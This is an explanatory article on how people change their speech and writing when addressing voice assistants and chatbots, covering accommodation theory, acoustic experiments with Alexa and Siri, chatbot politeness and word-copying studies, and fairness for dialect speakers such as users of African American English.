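# How people change their speech and writing for AI systems, and what this means for fairness across dialects and languages

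## What does it mean to adapt one's language to a machine?

People change how they talk and write to suit their audience. Linguists and psychologists call this accommodation and have studied it between people for about fifty years. More recently, people have also been accommodating to machines, including voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa or Apple's Siri, which convert speech to text and act on it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer written messages. The burden is much heavier for some users than for others. One user may only slow down a little for a smart speaker, while another drops the dialect she grew up with because the device keeps getting it wrong.

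Suppose someone in Atlanta is planning a cookout. She asks a friend, "You think it's gonna rain on us Saturday?" She asks a voice assistant, "Alexa, what is the weather on Saturday?", speaking slowly and pronouncing every consonant. To a chatbot she types "atlanta saturday afternoon chance of rain". Her question to the friend relies on shared knowledge of who "us" is and what is happening on Saturday. Her question to the assistant is a textbook sentence, and her chatbot query is a string of keywords, though plenty of people write to chatbots in long, courteous paragraphs instead. She wants the same information each time, so the differences must come from whom or what she is addressing, or from the medium, since people also type differently from how they talk.

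### How people accommodate to each other

The standard account of how people adapt their language to a partner is communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles began developing in the 1970s. *Accommodative Strategies as Core of the Theory* (Dragojevic, Gasiorek and Giles, 2016) describes a woman who could only whisper for a while and found that other people whispered back. They were converging, which means making their language more like their partner's.

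Divergence makes a speaker's language less like the other person's. Giles, Coupland and Coupland describe the best-known demonstration, from a Welsh language class, in *Communication, context, and consequence*. Adults learning Welsh answered survey questions from a man with a very English accent. When he called Welsh a "dying language with a dismal future", they broadened their Welsh accents. Some added Welsh words, and one woman said nothing for a while, then quietly conjugated a rude verb into the microphone. In maintenance, speakers leave their language as it is. When a researcher's assistant in Montreal asked bilingual pedestrians for directions in French, nearly half of the English speakers answered in English.

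Giles gives two motives for adjusting how one speaks. The first is social: people converge to win approval by seeming similar, and diverge to distinguish a group they value. The second is to be understood. Adjusting for comprehension need not make two speakers speak more alike, since a speaker may use plainer vocabulary, simpler syntax or a louder voice regardless of how the partner talks.

People also tend to converge more toward those with more status or power. Salespeople in Taiwan converged to shoppers more than shoppers did to them. Speakers of a stigmatised dialect are generally expected to move toward the standard variety, the form of a language treated as correct by schools and employers and in official writing. This expectation is strongest in settings like job interviews, and listeners tend to rate speakers who don't adapt as less intelligent and less friendly. But adapting may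 mean losing a valued part of one's identity, and speakers may be mocked by their own community.

Speakers adjust to their idea of the partner, which can be wrong. Giles and colleagues recount experiments with pairs who sounded alike at first but differed in status. The lower-status speakers sped up and became more standard while the higher-status speakers did the reverse, so their speech diverged even though each person believed they were becoming more like the other. Someone talking to a smart speaker has even less information about her partner, because she cannot see which sounds the recogniser handles well. Speakers who want to adjust may also be unable to. People accommodate most easily with forms they already know, and past a certain age few can adopt a new accent and maintain it.

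### Why do it for a machine?

Giles and Gardikiotis (2025), in *Communication Accommodation Theory*, ask why anyone accommodates to a smart speaker, whether from liking, fear or a wish to look good. They answer that "it depends" on the setting, the user's beliefs about machines and which identities are in play, which doesn't predict much. The wish to be understood carries over to machines more easily than the wish for approval, which a smart speaker cannot give. The pull of the standard variety probably carries over more easily too. A voice assistant takes orders and has little or no status, but it usually speaks in a standard accent, and users may reasonably suppose that it understands that accent.

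Several other explanations compete with this one or supplement it. The psychologists Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod argued in 2004 that convergence is largely automatic. Hearing a word or sentence structure makes it easier to produce, an effect called priming, so partners can converge without any social motive. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026) point out in *Who Accommodates Whom?* that this difference matters for chatbots, because a chatbot has no social motives but its sentences could still prime the person reading them. The two accounts also make different predictions about dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, a study of how chatbots reply to dialect speakers, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) note that priming should produce convergence toward every variety, while social accounts predict convergence toward prestigious ones. The same contrast applies to users. Studies of human conversation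 generally find convergence, but *Prediction and imitation in speech* reports that its extent varies a great deal between individuals and depends on who the partners are, which priming alone would not obviously predict.

Priming requires earlier language to copy, so it cannot explain a change that is already there in the first word. That change can be explained by audience design, the linguist Allan Bell's idea that speakers shape their style for the audience they have in mind. Bell drew his evidence from New Zealand newsreaders, who changed their pronunciation depending on the station they were reading for. On this view, a person who expects a machine to mishear her will speak carefully from the start, as she might with someone who is still learning her language.

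Clifford Nass and his colleagues, working in the 1990s, expected something close to the opposite. They claimed that computers are social actors. Once a machine gives off enough social cues, people treat it as they would treat another person, without thinking about it and even though they know it is a machine. In one experiment, people rated a computer more favourably when the same computer asked for the rating than when they gave it on paper, much as people soften criticism when they give it face to face. If this extends to language, people should talk to Alexa roughly as they talk to anyone.

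The evidence for Nass's view has weakened, at least for older machines. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* reports that the first direct replication of the politeness experiment found no effect. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the effect should still hold for chatbots because they are newer and give off stronger social cues than desktop computers did. That is a reasonable prediction, but it is not an experimental result like the failed replication.

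Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, propose that people can respond to machines mindlessly without treating them as they treat other people. When Nass began, most people had little experience with computers; even in 1997 fewer than 40% of American households owned one, compared with more than 80% in 2016. People have since had time to learn routines specific to machines, and may now follow them as unthinkingly as they follow the routine for ordering a beer. Cohn, Barreda and colleagues (2024), in *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, tested these two accounts by comparing how people speak to a person and to an Alexa device. Identical speech would favour Nass and a systematic difference would favour learned routines; they found a difference.

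That kind of difference does not distinguish learned routines from audience design, though, because both predict slow, careful speech to a device. Their predictions differ, if at all, when the device performs well. Someone designing her speech for this particular listener should relax once it has understood her a few times, whereas someone following a routine should keep speaking slowly and carefully. In practice, a routine may just be audience design that has become a habit, and most of these explanations can be true at once, of different features of the same sentence.

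### Three things that studies call accommodation

Much of the apparent disagreement in this field arises because researchers use one word for three behaviours that each need a different kind of evidence.

People use a distinct style with machines from the first word. Linguists call such a style a register, a set of adjustments that speakers make for a type of listener or situation, as they do for babies. To show that a register for machines exists, a study needs the same person to say the same things to a human and to a machine. Comparing people who phoned a human agent with other people who used a chatbot isn't enough, because the two groups may differ in age, patience or what they wanted. The study also has to control for the machine's mistakes, because people speak more carefully after any listener mishears them. Cohn and colleagues met both requirements by having each participant talk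 to an experimenter and to an Amazon Echo, both of which asked the same scripted questions and made the same staged errors. Speech that differs under those conditions is device-directed speech in the strict sense.

**Turn-by-turn convergence** develops in response to what the partner has just said. Here the difficulty is finding a baseline. Two people discussing printers will both say "printer", and that shows nothing about influence. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, uses a measure that takes one feature at a time:

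convergence = P(reply has the feature, given that the previous message had it) − P(reply has the feature)

If a user's messages contain a negative word 30% of the time overall, but 38% of the time right after a chatbot reply that contained one, the score is 0.08. Blevins measured about that score for negation among English-speaking ChatGPT users. Across all types of function word (pronouns, articles, prepositions and the like), users averaged 0.035, within the range Blevins found in conversations between people. ChatGPT averaged 0.068, so it adapted to its users about twice as much as they adapted to it.

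Chen and colleagues use a different baseline, a reply drawn at random from someone else's conversation. They count only how much more each user message resembles the chatbot's previous reply than the random one. They also measure how closely the chatbot's replies follow the user's messages, because if the chatbot has already copied the user, the user will look like the one who converged. In 1,319 English conversations, they found that users gradually became more like the chatbot in how they used personal pronouns. Blevins found no consistent rise over the course of conversations in eight languages. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues ask whether similarity grows, while Blevins asks how strongly each message responds to the last one. As Blevins notes, a steady response at every turn can add up to growing similarity.

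Neither design can show that people treat chatbots as they treat other people. Blevins's human comparison data are everyday dialogues and technical-support chats, which involve different people and topics and are only in English. Because the groups are separate, their averages could match even if every individual behaved differently toward chatbots and people. A user with a convergence score near zero may also still have adapted. *Mind the Style* (2026) tested whether users adopt a chatbot's style and found little sign that they became friendlier, more direct or wordier to match it. But someone who uses clipped commands throughout will show no convergence, even though she may have changed her language completely before the conversation began.

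Linguists call **a switch of dialect or language** code-switching. It can happen within a conversation or from one addressee to another. A bilingual who texts her mother in Tagalog and asks a chatbot for recipes in English has code-switched, and so has someone who speaks one dialect at home and another to Siri. To detect the switch, researchers have to know how the speaker talks or writes elsewhere, because a chat log entirely in standard English looks the same whether the writer has no other dialect or did not use it with the chatbot. As with the other two behaviours, researchers need to compare how the same person addresses a human and a machine, but here the choice of human matters more. Many dialect speakers also switch when talking to a stranger from a university. If that stranger is the comparison, their speech to the person and to the machine may match, and the study will miss both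 switches. The human partner needs to be someone with whom the speaker would use the dialect.

### Dialect, and why it is not error

A dialect is a variety of a language with its own regular grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation, so everyone speaks one. The standard variety is the dialect that institutions adopted, and its prestige comes from those institutions and the people who run them. Sociolinguists use the term standard-language ideology for the belief that this variety is correct and the others are failed attempts at it.

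AI researchers have studied African American English (AAE) more than any other dialect. Many African Americans speak it, as do some other people. Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) call it African American Language in *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities*. Other names include African American Vernacular English and Ebonics, and speakers differ over which they prefer. One request that Kou and colleagues put to chatbots shows two features of AAE. The writer buys tickets for "my sister, who keep dragging me to the movies", and reports that "the budget been canceled".

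Standard English adds *-s* to a verb after *he*, *she* or *it*, but not after *I*, *you*, *we* or *they*. AAE uses the same form for all of them, as in "who keep", without losing any meaning. "The budget been canceled" leaves out *has*, which a listener can recover from *been*. Habitual *be* expresses a meaning for which standard English has no single verb form. "She be working" means that she works regularly, even if she isn't working now, while "she working" means that she is at work now. Using "she be working" to mean only this minute is a mistake in AAE, which shows that AAE has its own rules. Linguists don't call these forms errors because they are regular, speakers share them, and children learn them as they learn any grammar.

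Speakers don't use every feature of their dialect every time they could, so a text can be more or less dialectal. Kou and colleagues measure this by counting the places where a dialect form could occur and calculating the share where it does. A text with three African American English forms in four possible places scores 0.75. Adaptation can also be partial, so a speaker might keep her vowels but add the *-s* that her dialect can leave out.

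Cunningham and colleagues list education, employment, housing and criminal justice among the settings where speakers of African American English (AAE) face discrimination over their language. Some speakers switch to the standard variety to avoid it, and they brought that habit to voice assistants.

### Two measures of what goes wrong

For speech, the usual yardstick is word error rate. It adds up the words that a recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, and divides by the number of words the person actually said. Suppose a man says "he be late when it rain" and the transcript reads "he'll be late when it rains":

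(2 substitutions + 0 dropped + 0 inserted) ÷ 6 words spoken = 33%

Word error rate is a fair guide to how often a recogniser goes wrong, but a poor one to how much its errors matter. It counts these two errors equally, although replacing "rain" with "rains" doesn't change the sense, while replacing "he" with "he'll" turns a remark about what usually happens into a prediction.

Fairness researchers call it a quality-of-service harm when a product works less well for some groups than for others. An assistant can be sold to everyone at the same price and still fail more often for some buyers, or work for them only with effort. Cunningham and colleagues interviewed one AAE speaker who had stopped talking to his Google Home and left it to his daughter. Part of this harm shows up as a dialect gap, the difference in a system's performance between equivalent input in a dialect and in the standard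 variety. The gap does not measure the effort speakers make. Someone who gets her error rate down to 5% by dropping her dialect has had worse service than someone who gets 5% talking as she does at home, even though their error rates are the same.

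## Do people speak differently to voice assistants than to other people?

Most experiments that compare speech to voice assistants with speech to people find a difference, but it is usually small, and its details vary between experiments. The most complete comparison is the Amazon Echo experiment by Cohn and colleagues.

### Talking to Alexa and to an experimenter

The participants were 68 university students and 49 children aged 7 to 12. All were native English speakers from California, and nearly all had used a voice assistant before. Over a video call, the listener (Alexa or the experimenter) asked "What's number one?" and the participant read out a sentence such as "The word is pig." The listener then either confirmed the word or named two possibilities, as in "I heard pick or pig", and asked for the sentence again. Each listener was unsure about 4 of 24 words. The Echo played a timed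 script without using speech recognition, so it could not make unplanned errors.

Participants took longer over the same sentence when Alexa was listening, and they pitched it higher. The paper's coefficients measure distance from the overall average, with Alexa on one side and the experimenter on the other, so the gap between the two listeners is twice the coefficient:

duration: 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 on a (natural) logarithmic scale, or about 10% longer

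pitch: 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 semitones higher

The average rise in pitch was about a sixth of a semitone, which is the step between neighbouring keys on a piano. Most of that rise came from the children, who raised their pitch by 0.26 semitones for Alexa, while adults raised theirs by only 0.06. Both groups also spoke more slowly, with adults lengthening their sentences by about 13% and children by about 8%.

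When a listener misheard, participants repeated the sentence about 4% more slowly, whether the listener was Alexa or the experimenter. Children also raised their pitch further for Alexa, widening the gap between their pitch to Alexa and to the experimenter from roughly 0.15 semitones on a first attempt to 0.35 when repeating a misheard sentence. People usually shorten a word they have just said, and participants did so after the experimenter heard them correctly, but with Alexa they kept the sentence long.

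Cohn and colleagues could not measure loudness because the video-call software evened out the volume. This gap matters because several other studies report that people speak more loudly to machines.

### What people do after an error

Researchers began studying speech to computers largely because early recognisers failed so often. Oviatt, Levow and colleagues (1996), in *Modeling hyperarticulate speech during human-computer error resolution*, used a system that produced fake recognition errors at a chosen rate. This let them compare the same words from the same speaker just before and after an error. After an error, people switched to a slow, over-clear pronunciation, called hyperarticulation.

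*Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1998) summarises early results on how people repeat themselves after a system fails to recognise their speech. Repeated sentences were 12% longer on average and had 92% more pauses, and the pauses were 75% longer. Speech lengthened by about the same amount whether the system failed on 6.5% or 20% of utterances. At the higher rate, speakers also sharpened their consonants, saying "forty" with a crisp *t* where they had said "fordy", and they hesitated less. Oviatt and colleagues proposed a two-stage model in which occasional errors change only the timing of speech, while frequent errors change timing, articulation and pitch. They worried that recognisers trained on ordinary speech would be less accurate on speech altered in these ways.

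These experiments had no human listener, so they don't show that people hyperarticulate because the listener is a machine. *Computer- and Human-Directed Speech Before and After Correction* (Burnham, Joeffry and Rice, 2010) compared speech to a machine with speech to a person. Twenty-four students in Sydney answered questions from a talking head with a synthetic voice and from an experimenter on the same screen, and both listeners made errors in a third of the exchanges. The researchers measured how far apart the students' "ee", "oo" and "ah" vowels were, a standard measure of clear speech. The vowels were further apart when students spoke to the talking head than to the experimenter, and further apart after an error by either listener. Errors by the talking head did not have a larger effect than errors by the experimenter.

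Cohn and Zellou (2021), in *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments*, found much the same with 53 adults and recorded voices. After an error, speakers became louder, slower and higher-pitched, equally for Alexa and for a woman called Melissa. So people seem to repair errors in mostly the same way with any listener, and they add these changes to the style they already use for machines. The children's extra rise in pitch for Alexa is an exception.

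Participants in these experiments also couldn't reword what they said, which may be the repair adults use most, because they had to repeat a fixed sentence. Cohn and colleagues cite a Swedish museum study in which children aged 9 to 12 responded to an avatar's errors with louder, more exaggerated speech, while adults tended to rephrase. They also cite a study in which most American preschoolers playing a game with Alexa got louder after an error, and about a third tried a different wording or pronunciation.

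### Which differences recur

Cohn, Segedin and Zellou (2022), in *Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech*, ran the same task at two error rates. They told participants they would talk to Siri and to a real person, though both voices were recordings. With 30 participants and errors on 14% of trials, people spoke about 3 decibels louder to Siri and varied their pitch less. With 31 new participants and errors on 61% of trials, loudness did not differ overall, but a difference grew as the task went on.

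The German Voice Assistant Conversation Corpus was recorded under more natural conditions. Its 25 speakers sat in a room furnished like a living room and used an Alexa device to make appointments and answer quiz questions, while a human partner helped them. Two analyses of the recordings found that people spoke more loudly to Alexa, but found no difference in pace.

| Machine listener | Source | Errors | Pace | Loudness | Pitch |
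|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa on an Echo | Cohn and colleagues | 17% | slower | not measured | higher, mainly in children |
| Siri, recorded | Cohn and colleagues | 14% | no difference in vowel length | louder | same level, narrower range |
| Siri, recorded | Cohn and colleagues | 61% | no difference in vowel length | louder over time | lower over time, wider range over time |
| Alexa, recorded | Cohn and Zellou | 50% | slower | no difference | slightly higher, more varied |
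| Talking head | Burnham and colleagues | 33% | unclear | not measured | no difference |
| Alexa in a living room | German corpus | not controlled | no difference | louder | higher in one analysis |

(The pace of speech to the talking head is unclear because the paper's text reports longer vowels to the computer, while its table of averages has shorter ones.)

No single feature appears throughout the table. Slower speech and louder speech each recur, but no study that measured both found them together. People slowed down for the recorded Alexa without getting louder, and got louder for Siri and the living-room Alexa without slowing down. Both changes make speech easier to follow, so perhaps one can substitute for the other, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. Some of the effects are also tiny. Cohn and Zellou's participants slowed down by less than a tenth of a syllable per second.

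Pitch is the least reliable feature, partly because speakers may be shifting their pitch toward that of the voice they hear (convergence). In the German corpus, Alexa had a female voice and the human partner was a man, so a higher pitch to Alexa could be convergence. The Siri voice was about four semitones lower than the human voice in the same comparison, which could explain why people lowered their pitch to Siri. Convergence cannot explain Cohn and Zellou's result, because their Alexa voice was lower and less varied in pitch than the human voice, yet speakers used a higher and more varied pitch with Alexa. Children's behavior also varies. Cohn and colleagues cite a German study in which 5- and 6-year-olds raised their pitch and volume more for an apparent human than for a voice assistant.

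Recordings of everyday use probably exaggerate the effect of knowing that the listener is a machine. In the living room, people gave Alexa commands but discussed things with their partner, so the task changed along with the listener. Akhtiamov, Siegert and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Using Complexity-Identical Human- and Machine-Directed Utterances to Investigate Addressee Detection* by using a second German collection, in which 30 speakers phoned to book restaurant tables. They spoke sometimes with a human agent and sometimes with what they believed was an automated system, and both gave the same replies. Native German listeners who heard clips of the calls correctly identified which one the caller was addressing 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The researchers' best classifier reached 63%.

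A faint but real difference remained. A classifier trained only on the phone calls was better at distinguishing speech to a machine from speech to a person in the living-room recordings than in new phone calls. It must have picked up some feature of machine-directed speech that is common to both settings and stronger when people have to switch between a person and a device in one conversation.

### Do more humanlike voices shrink the difference?

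We might expect people to speak differently to voice assistants. Before running their Siri experiments, Cohn and colleagues had 23 other students rate Siri's voice and a woman's voice on scales of 0 to 100. The students rated Siri 86 points less humanlike than the woman and 40 points less likely to understand them. They had only heard the voices, so the sound of a synthetic voice was enough to lower their expectations.

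But thinking of a device as humanlike doesn't, by itself, seem to change people's speech much. After the Echo experiment, about half of the adults and half of the children said that Alexa seemed at least a little like a real person. These participants had slowed down and raised their pitch for Alexa about as much as the others. The only hint of a difference was that they shortened their repeated sentences more once Alexa had heard them correctly, as people do with a human listener. Cohn and colleagues found this in an analysis they added afterwards, and they call their interpretation speculative.

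Convergence, the tendency to imitate how another speaker talks, may be stronger when a voice assistant sounds more human. In *Imitating Siri*, Cohn, Segedin and Zellou had people repeat words after Siri voices and human voices, and found that they imitated the Siri voices less. *Will AI shape the way we speak?* (2025), a review, concludes that how closely people match an artificial speaker's pitch, volume and pace can depend on how polite and how human it seems. A more humanlike voice could therefore lead people to sound more like the assistant but do little to change how carefully they speak to it.

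All the acoustic comparisons above used older or scripted voices, so they may overstate how differently people speak to assistants built on language models. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, released in 2024, had to wait for the user to stop talking. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*, the GPT-Live-1 models that replace it acknowledge users while they are still speaking. Human listeners do this too, with nods and murmurs, from which a speaker can tell straight away that she doesn't need to slow down. This feedback could reduce the difference more than a warmer voice would.

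Mahmood et al. (2025) studied how conversations with a voice assistant that ran on ChatGPT unfold and break down. People described medical symptoms to it, made plans or debated with an opinionated AI. In one exchange, the assistant at first declined to name brands of medication, then listed some with a warning when the user asked again. Speaking more clearly doesn't help with a refusal. If recognisers rarely mishear and the remaining problems come from what the assistant can or will answer, people may come to repair conversations mainly by rewording, as the Swedish adults did.

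### Expectation, reaction or routine

People might speak carefully to a machine because it has just misrecognized their words, because they expect it to, or because they have learned to talk to machines that way.

Errors during the conversation can't fully explain why people speak differently to voice assistants. In the Echo experiment, both listeners made the same number of errors, and people still spoke differently to Alexa. They probably weren't still adjusting to its last mistake, because the Echo's errors came about ten utterances apart. In earlier work that Burnham and colleagues cite, speakers returned to their normal style four to seven utterances after an error.

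Expecting to be misunderstood is a better explanation, since it accounts for why people start out speaking carefully and may account for the children's pitch. Cohn and colleagues cite a study in which a voice assistant correctly answered only half of the queries from 5- to 10-year-olds, so children have good reason to expect trouble. But children also raised their pitch more than adults did when correcting errors in general, so the higher pitch may just be how children try to be clear. Speakers don't seem to need a personal history of errors to adjust their speech. Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers' pitch variation and rate adjustments*, found that speakers slowed down for an imagined assistant regardless of how often they reported being misrecognised.

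The two Siri experiments come closest to directly testing whether expectations affect how people speak. If they do, the effect should be largest when the listener makes few errors, because people then have little else to go on. This fits the results: people spoke louder to Siri than to a person overall at the low error rate, but not at the high one. The comparison is rough, because the researchers analysed the two groups separately. People also kept getting louder to Siri as the low-error experiment went on, even though it heard them correctly 86% of the time, which neither expectations nor a fixed routine would predict.

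Cohn and colleagues favour the explanation that people follow a fixed routine when they talk to Alexa, partly because people kept speaking slowly after it had heard them correctly. But people would also speak slowly for all twenty sentences if they were slow to change their minds about Alexa. A better test would use a listener that never mishears and run for hours or over several days. Half of the participants would hear beforehand that the system is nearly perfect. If people speak carefully because they expect to be misheard, the reassured group should speak more casually from the first word, and the other group should do so later. If people follow a fixed routine, both groups should stay careful to the end. If only actual errors matter, neither group should speak differently to the machine than to a person.

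## Do people write differently to chatbots than to other people?

A typed message has no pitch, pace or loudness, so people can't make most of the changes they make for a voice assistant. They can still change their wording, spelling, grammar and tone, and with chatbots they usually do. They tend to be blunter than they are with people, and often briefer. During a conversation, however, they adopt a chatbot's words about as readily as another person's.

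### What customers write

Customer service allows a useful comparison because people bring similar problems to human agents and to chatbots. In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang and Yu (2025) compared customers' messages to human agents with customers' messages to chatbots that ran on large language models. They used one such model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Messages to human agents scored 14.5% higher on politeness and formality, 5.3% higher on grammar and 1.4% higher on variety of vocabulary. Scores for informativeness, clarity and emotional intensity were about the same.

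These gaps are modest on a five-point scale. Zhang and Yu report only relative differences, but if messages to chatbots averaged 2.5 for politeness, messages to people would have averaged about 2.9 (2.5 × 1.145). They also describe the chatbot messages as shorter, although none of their six scores measures length.

The scores can't show whether customers used more or less of their dialect with the chatbot. The model was instructed to judge whether a message was polite or formal as opposed to informal or slangy, so a friendly message full of slang could score badly. It was also instructed to judge whether the grammar was correct, and a language model might well mark down "she working". Outsiders can't check the scores against human judgement either, because the messages are private.

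Zhang and Yu also don't say whether the same customers wrote both sets of messages, and people who end up with a chatbot may write bluntly to everyone. *A Case Study of User Communication Styles with Customer Service Agents* (Hewitt and Beaver, 2020), an older study, partly avoids this problem. Hewitt and Beaver analysed chats at a financial company whose website offered a virtual agent, a pre-ChatGPT kind of chatbot that handled common requests such as waiving a fee. In 8,324 of the conversations, the customer started with the virtual agent and then moved to a human in the same session.

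| Per customer turn | Human only | Virtual agent only | Moved: to the agent | Moved: to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 14.3 | 9.1 | 8.1 | 12.5 |
| Misspelled words | 4.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 4.6% |
| Expressions of thanks | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| "You" and similar words | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The last two columns describe the same people, so differences between chatbot users and everyone else can't explain why their messages grew longer and more grateful. But customers moved to a human when the agent couldn't help, and harder problems take more explaining. People also tend to say thank you at the end, once someone has solved the problem. And Hewitt and Beaver combined consecutive messages to a human into one turn, which makes those turns look longer.

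The difference in spelling is harder to explain away. Some of the words counted as written to the agent came from links that customers clicked, which contain no typos, but leaving those words out only raises the error rate from 1.6% to about 2.1%. These customers do seem to have typed more carefully for the machine. Zhang and Yu's customers, however, wrote less grammatically to a chatbot. The results may differ because a string of keywords can be ungrammatical and still perfectly spelled, but people may also have learned that a language model can handle mistakes that a virtual agent in 2020 could not.

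Some people take more care when writing to a chatbot than to a person. In interviews for *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computing students compared how they wrote to a human tutor and to an AI tutor. One checked their spelling to make things easier for the AI. Seven said they gave the AI more explicit detail because they expected a human to infer what they needed. Three did the opposite, including one who organised their thoughts before writing to the human but left the AI to do the organising.

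### Is it the machine or the setting?

Researchers can test whether people change their language because a partner is a machine by keeping the partner the same and changing only what they call it. Tey, Mazar and colleagues (2024), in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots*, recruited 1,261 people to spend two and a half minutes inventing a funny caption with a partner. The partner was always GPT-4, but half of the time the researchers introduced it as a person called Alex. People who thought they had an AI partner were more demanding, showed less warmth and treated the partner more as a means to an end, but they were not significantly less polite.

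The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers had told "Alex" to write more like a human, so the label wasn't quite the only difference. Still, the result suggests that believing a partner is a machine makes people bossier but doesn't necessarily make them drop "please". The politeness gap in customer service may come more from the setting, or from habits specific to companies' chatbots.

Comparisons between websites produce much larger gaps, which are harder to interpret. Qi and Zhao (2026), in *Social friction vs. cognitive efficiency*, used 30,000 turns to compare people's chats with language models to questions on Stack Exchange, a group of public question-and-answer sites. Hedges such as "maybe" and markers of politeness were almost absent from the chats, and users gave orders where Stack Exchange users made requests. But Stack Exchange users are asking strangers in public, on a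 site whose rules require evidence of prior effort, and they might hedge less when texting a close friend for help. Qi and Zhao acknowledge that their comparison does not separate the effect of the site's rules from the effect of a human audience.

Chat logs show that users are rarely overtly polite to chatbots, but not that they are less polite to chatbots than to other people. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analysed about 250,000 conversations with Claude from spring 2026, using an automated classifier that labelled 81.5% of users blunt, 11.6% neutral and 5.6% polite. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) reported that 4.7% of real users were polite and 95% neutral. The two studies found similar shares of polite users, but the first labelled most of the others blunt and the second labelled them neutral. Many messages between colleagues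 would also be labelled blunt or neutral.

Message length varies even more. In the GPT-4o conversations that Chen and colleagues studied, the median user message was about 18 words long, but the mean was 324 because some users pasted in long documents or prompts. Whether people write shorter messages to chatbots than to other people could therefore depend on which of the two measures is used.

How politely people write to a chatbot may affect the answers they get. In the simulated dialogues of *Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026), the user's style, from very polite to purely efficient, changed both the length of the chatbot's replies and how much information they contained. If the same happens with real users, blunt and polite writers could get different amounts of information for the same question.

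### What happens when a system expects the other style

Companies often train chatbots on transcripts of conversations with human agents. Hewitt and Beaver's firm did so, and its staff were sometimes surprised by what the virtual agent failed to understand once customers began using it. Zhang and Yu tested two remedies on intent detection, a task in which a model reads a customer's first message and picks the customer's goal from a list.

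They trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on 13,000 messages to human agents and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. For the first remedy, they had Claude rewrite the training messages in two styles. The minimal style was blunt and ungrammatical, so that a courteous enquiry about a trip became "paris next month. flights hotels?" The enriched style added greetings, thanks and fuller sentences. For the second remedy, they left the training data unchanged and had Claude rewrite any customer message that scored 2 or below on grammar, politeness or vocabulary to resemble a message to a human agent.

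| Training messages | Test messages | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As written | baseline |
| Minimal style only | As written | −2.6% |
| Enriched style only | As written | −1.8% |
| Original, minimal and enriched | As written | +2.9% |
| Original | Rewritten | −1.9% |

Only the mixture of styles helped. The minimal style did worst, although it was meant to imitate how people write to chatbots. The rewriting exaggerated the difference, since minimal messages scored 15.8% lower on grammar than the originals, while real messages to chatbots scored only about 5% lower than messages to people. A model trained only on fragments was probably no better prepared for real customers than one trained only on polite prose.

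The effects are small. If the baseline model classified 80% of the 1,357 test messages correctly, a gain of 2.9% is about 31 more correct answers, and a loss of 1.9% is about 21 fewer. The mixed set combined the other three, so some of its advantage may come from having more examples. Zhang and Yu suggest that rewriting customers' messages reduced accuracy because it blurred details that showed what they wanted. They didn't test dialect, but a rewriter that standardized "she be working" to "she is working" would change its meaning.

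### Borrowing a computer's words

Long before chatbots were fluent, psychologists found that people copied words from a computer more than from a person. *Linguistic alignment between people and computers* (Branigan, Pickering and colleagues, 2010) reviews experiments in which participants and an unseen partner took turns naming pictures by typing. The partner was always the same scripted program, but the researchers told some participants that it was a person and others that it was a computer.

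In one experiment, participants named a picture twice, for example as a "bench", and saw both times that their partner had understood. The partner then called it a "seat", a name that people rarely choose for that picture. When their turn came again, participants switched to the unusual name 67% of the time if they believed their partner was a computer, compared with 15% if they believed it was a human.

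Branigan and colleagues' explanation is that people doubted whether the computer knew any other word, even after it had shown that it did. In another experiment that supports this, all participants knew their partner was a computer, but some saw a start-up screen for a "Basic" version with a 1987 copyright date, and others saw one for an "Advanced" professional edition. The program behaved identically in both cases, yet participants copied its words more when it was presented as the basic version. Affection or courtesy would probably not make people copy a program more because it seemed worse. Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011), in *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, found the same pattern across five experiments, in both typed and spoken conversation.

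The result for speech is in dispute. *Let's Talk about Dialogue* describes other experiments in which people copied a talking computer's words and sentence structures as much as a person's. How sophisticated the computer's voice sounded made no difference either, although people judged the more robotic voice less competent. This copying looks more like priming than a judgement about what the partner can understand.

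If people copy a computer because they think it is limited, they should copy a fluent chatbot less. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) predicts this, on the grounds that few people now regard language models as poor users of language. A picture game with GPT-5 also suggests this, although for a different reason. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) had pairs take turns describing abstract figures for each other to identify. The researchers didn't tell participants what kind of partner they had, but 83% of those who played with GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI.

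In one experiment, pairs of people describing figures to each other soon settled on short nicknames such as "the ice skater", and their descriptions shrank from 20 words to 6. GPT-5 described the figures as arrangements of triangles and squares, and often ignored the nicknames that people offered. By the last round, pairs of people shared 43% of their wording from one description of a figure to the next, compared with 30% for a person and GPT-5. People also wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people, so they aren't always brief with machines. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to use short analogies, the messages became as short as those between people, but the partners still shared less wording than pairs of people did, which suggests that settling on a word takes some understanding between partners as well as a willingness to copy.

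### Convergence in real conversations

Experiments like these use a single task and a partner who follows a script or plays a game. Blevins instead used WildChat, a large collection of conversations that ChatGPT users agreed to share, and measured convergence by comparing how often people used a feature right after the chatbot did with how often they used it overall. Users' convergence with ChatGPT on nouns (0.141) was close to the level between people (0.10 to 0.13), and the same was true for function words. ChatGPT's own score for nouns was 0.442, more than three times its users' score.

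A shared topic could inflate the noun scores, so Blevins counted mainly nouns that have a synonym, which left the writer some choice.

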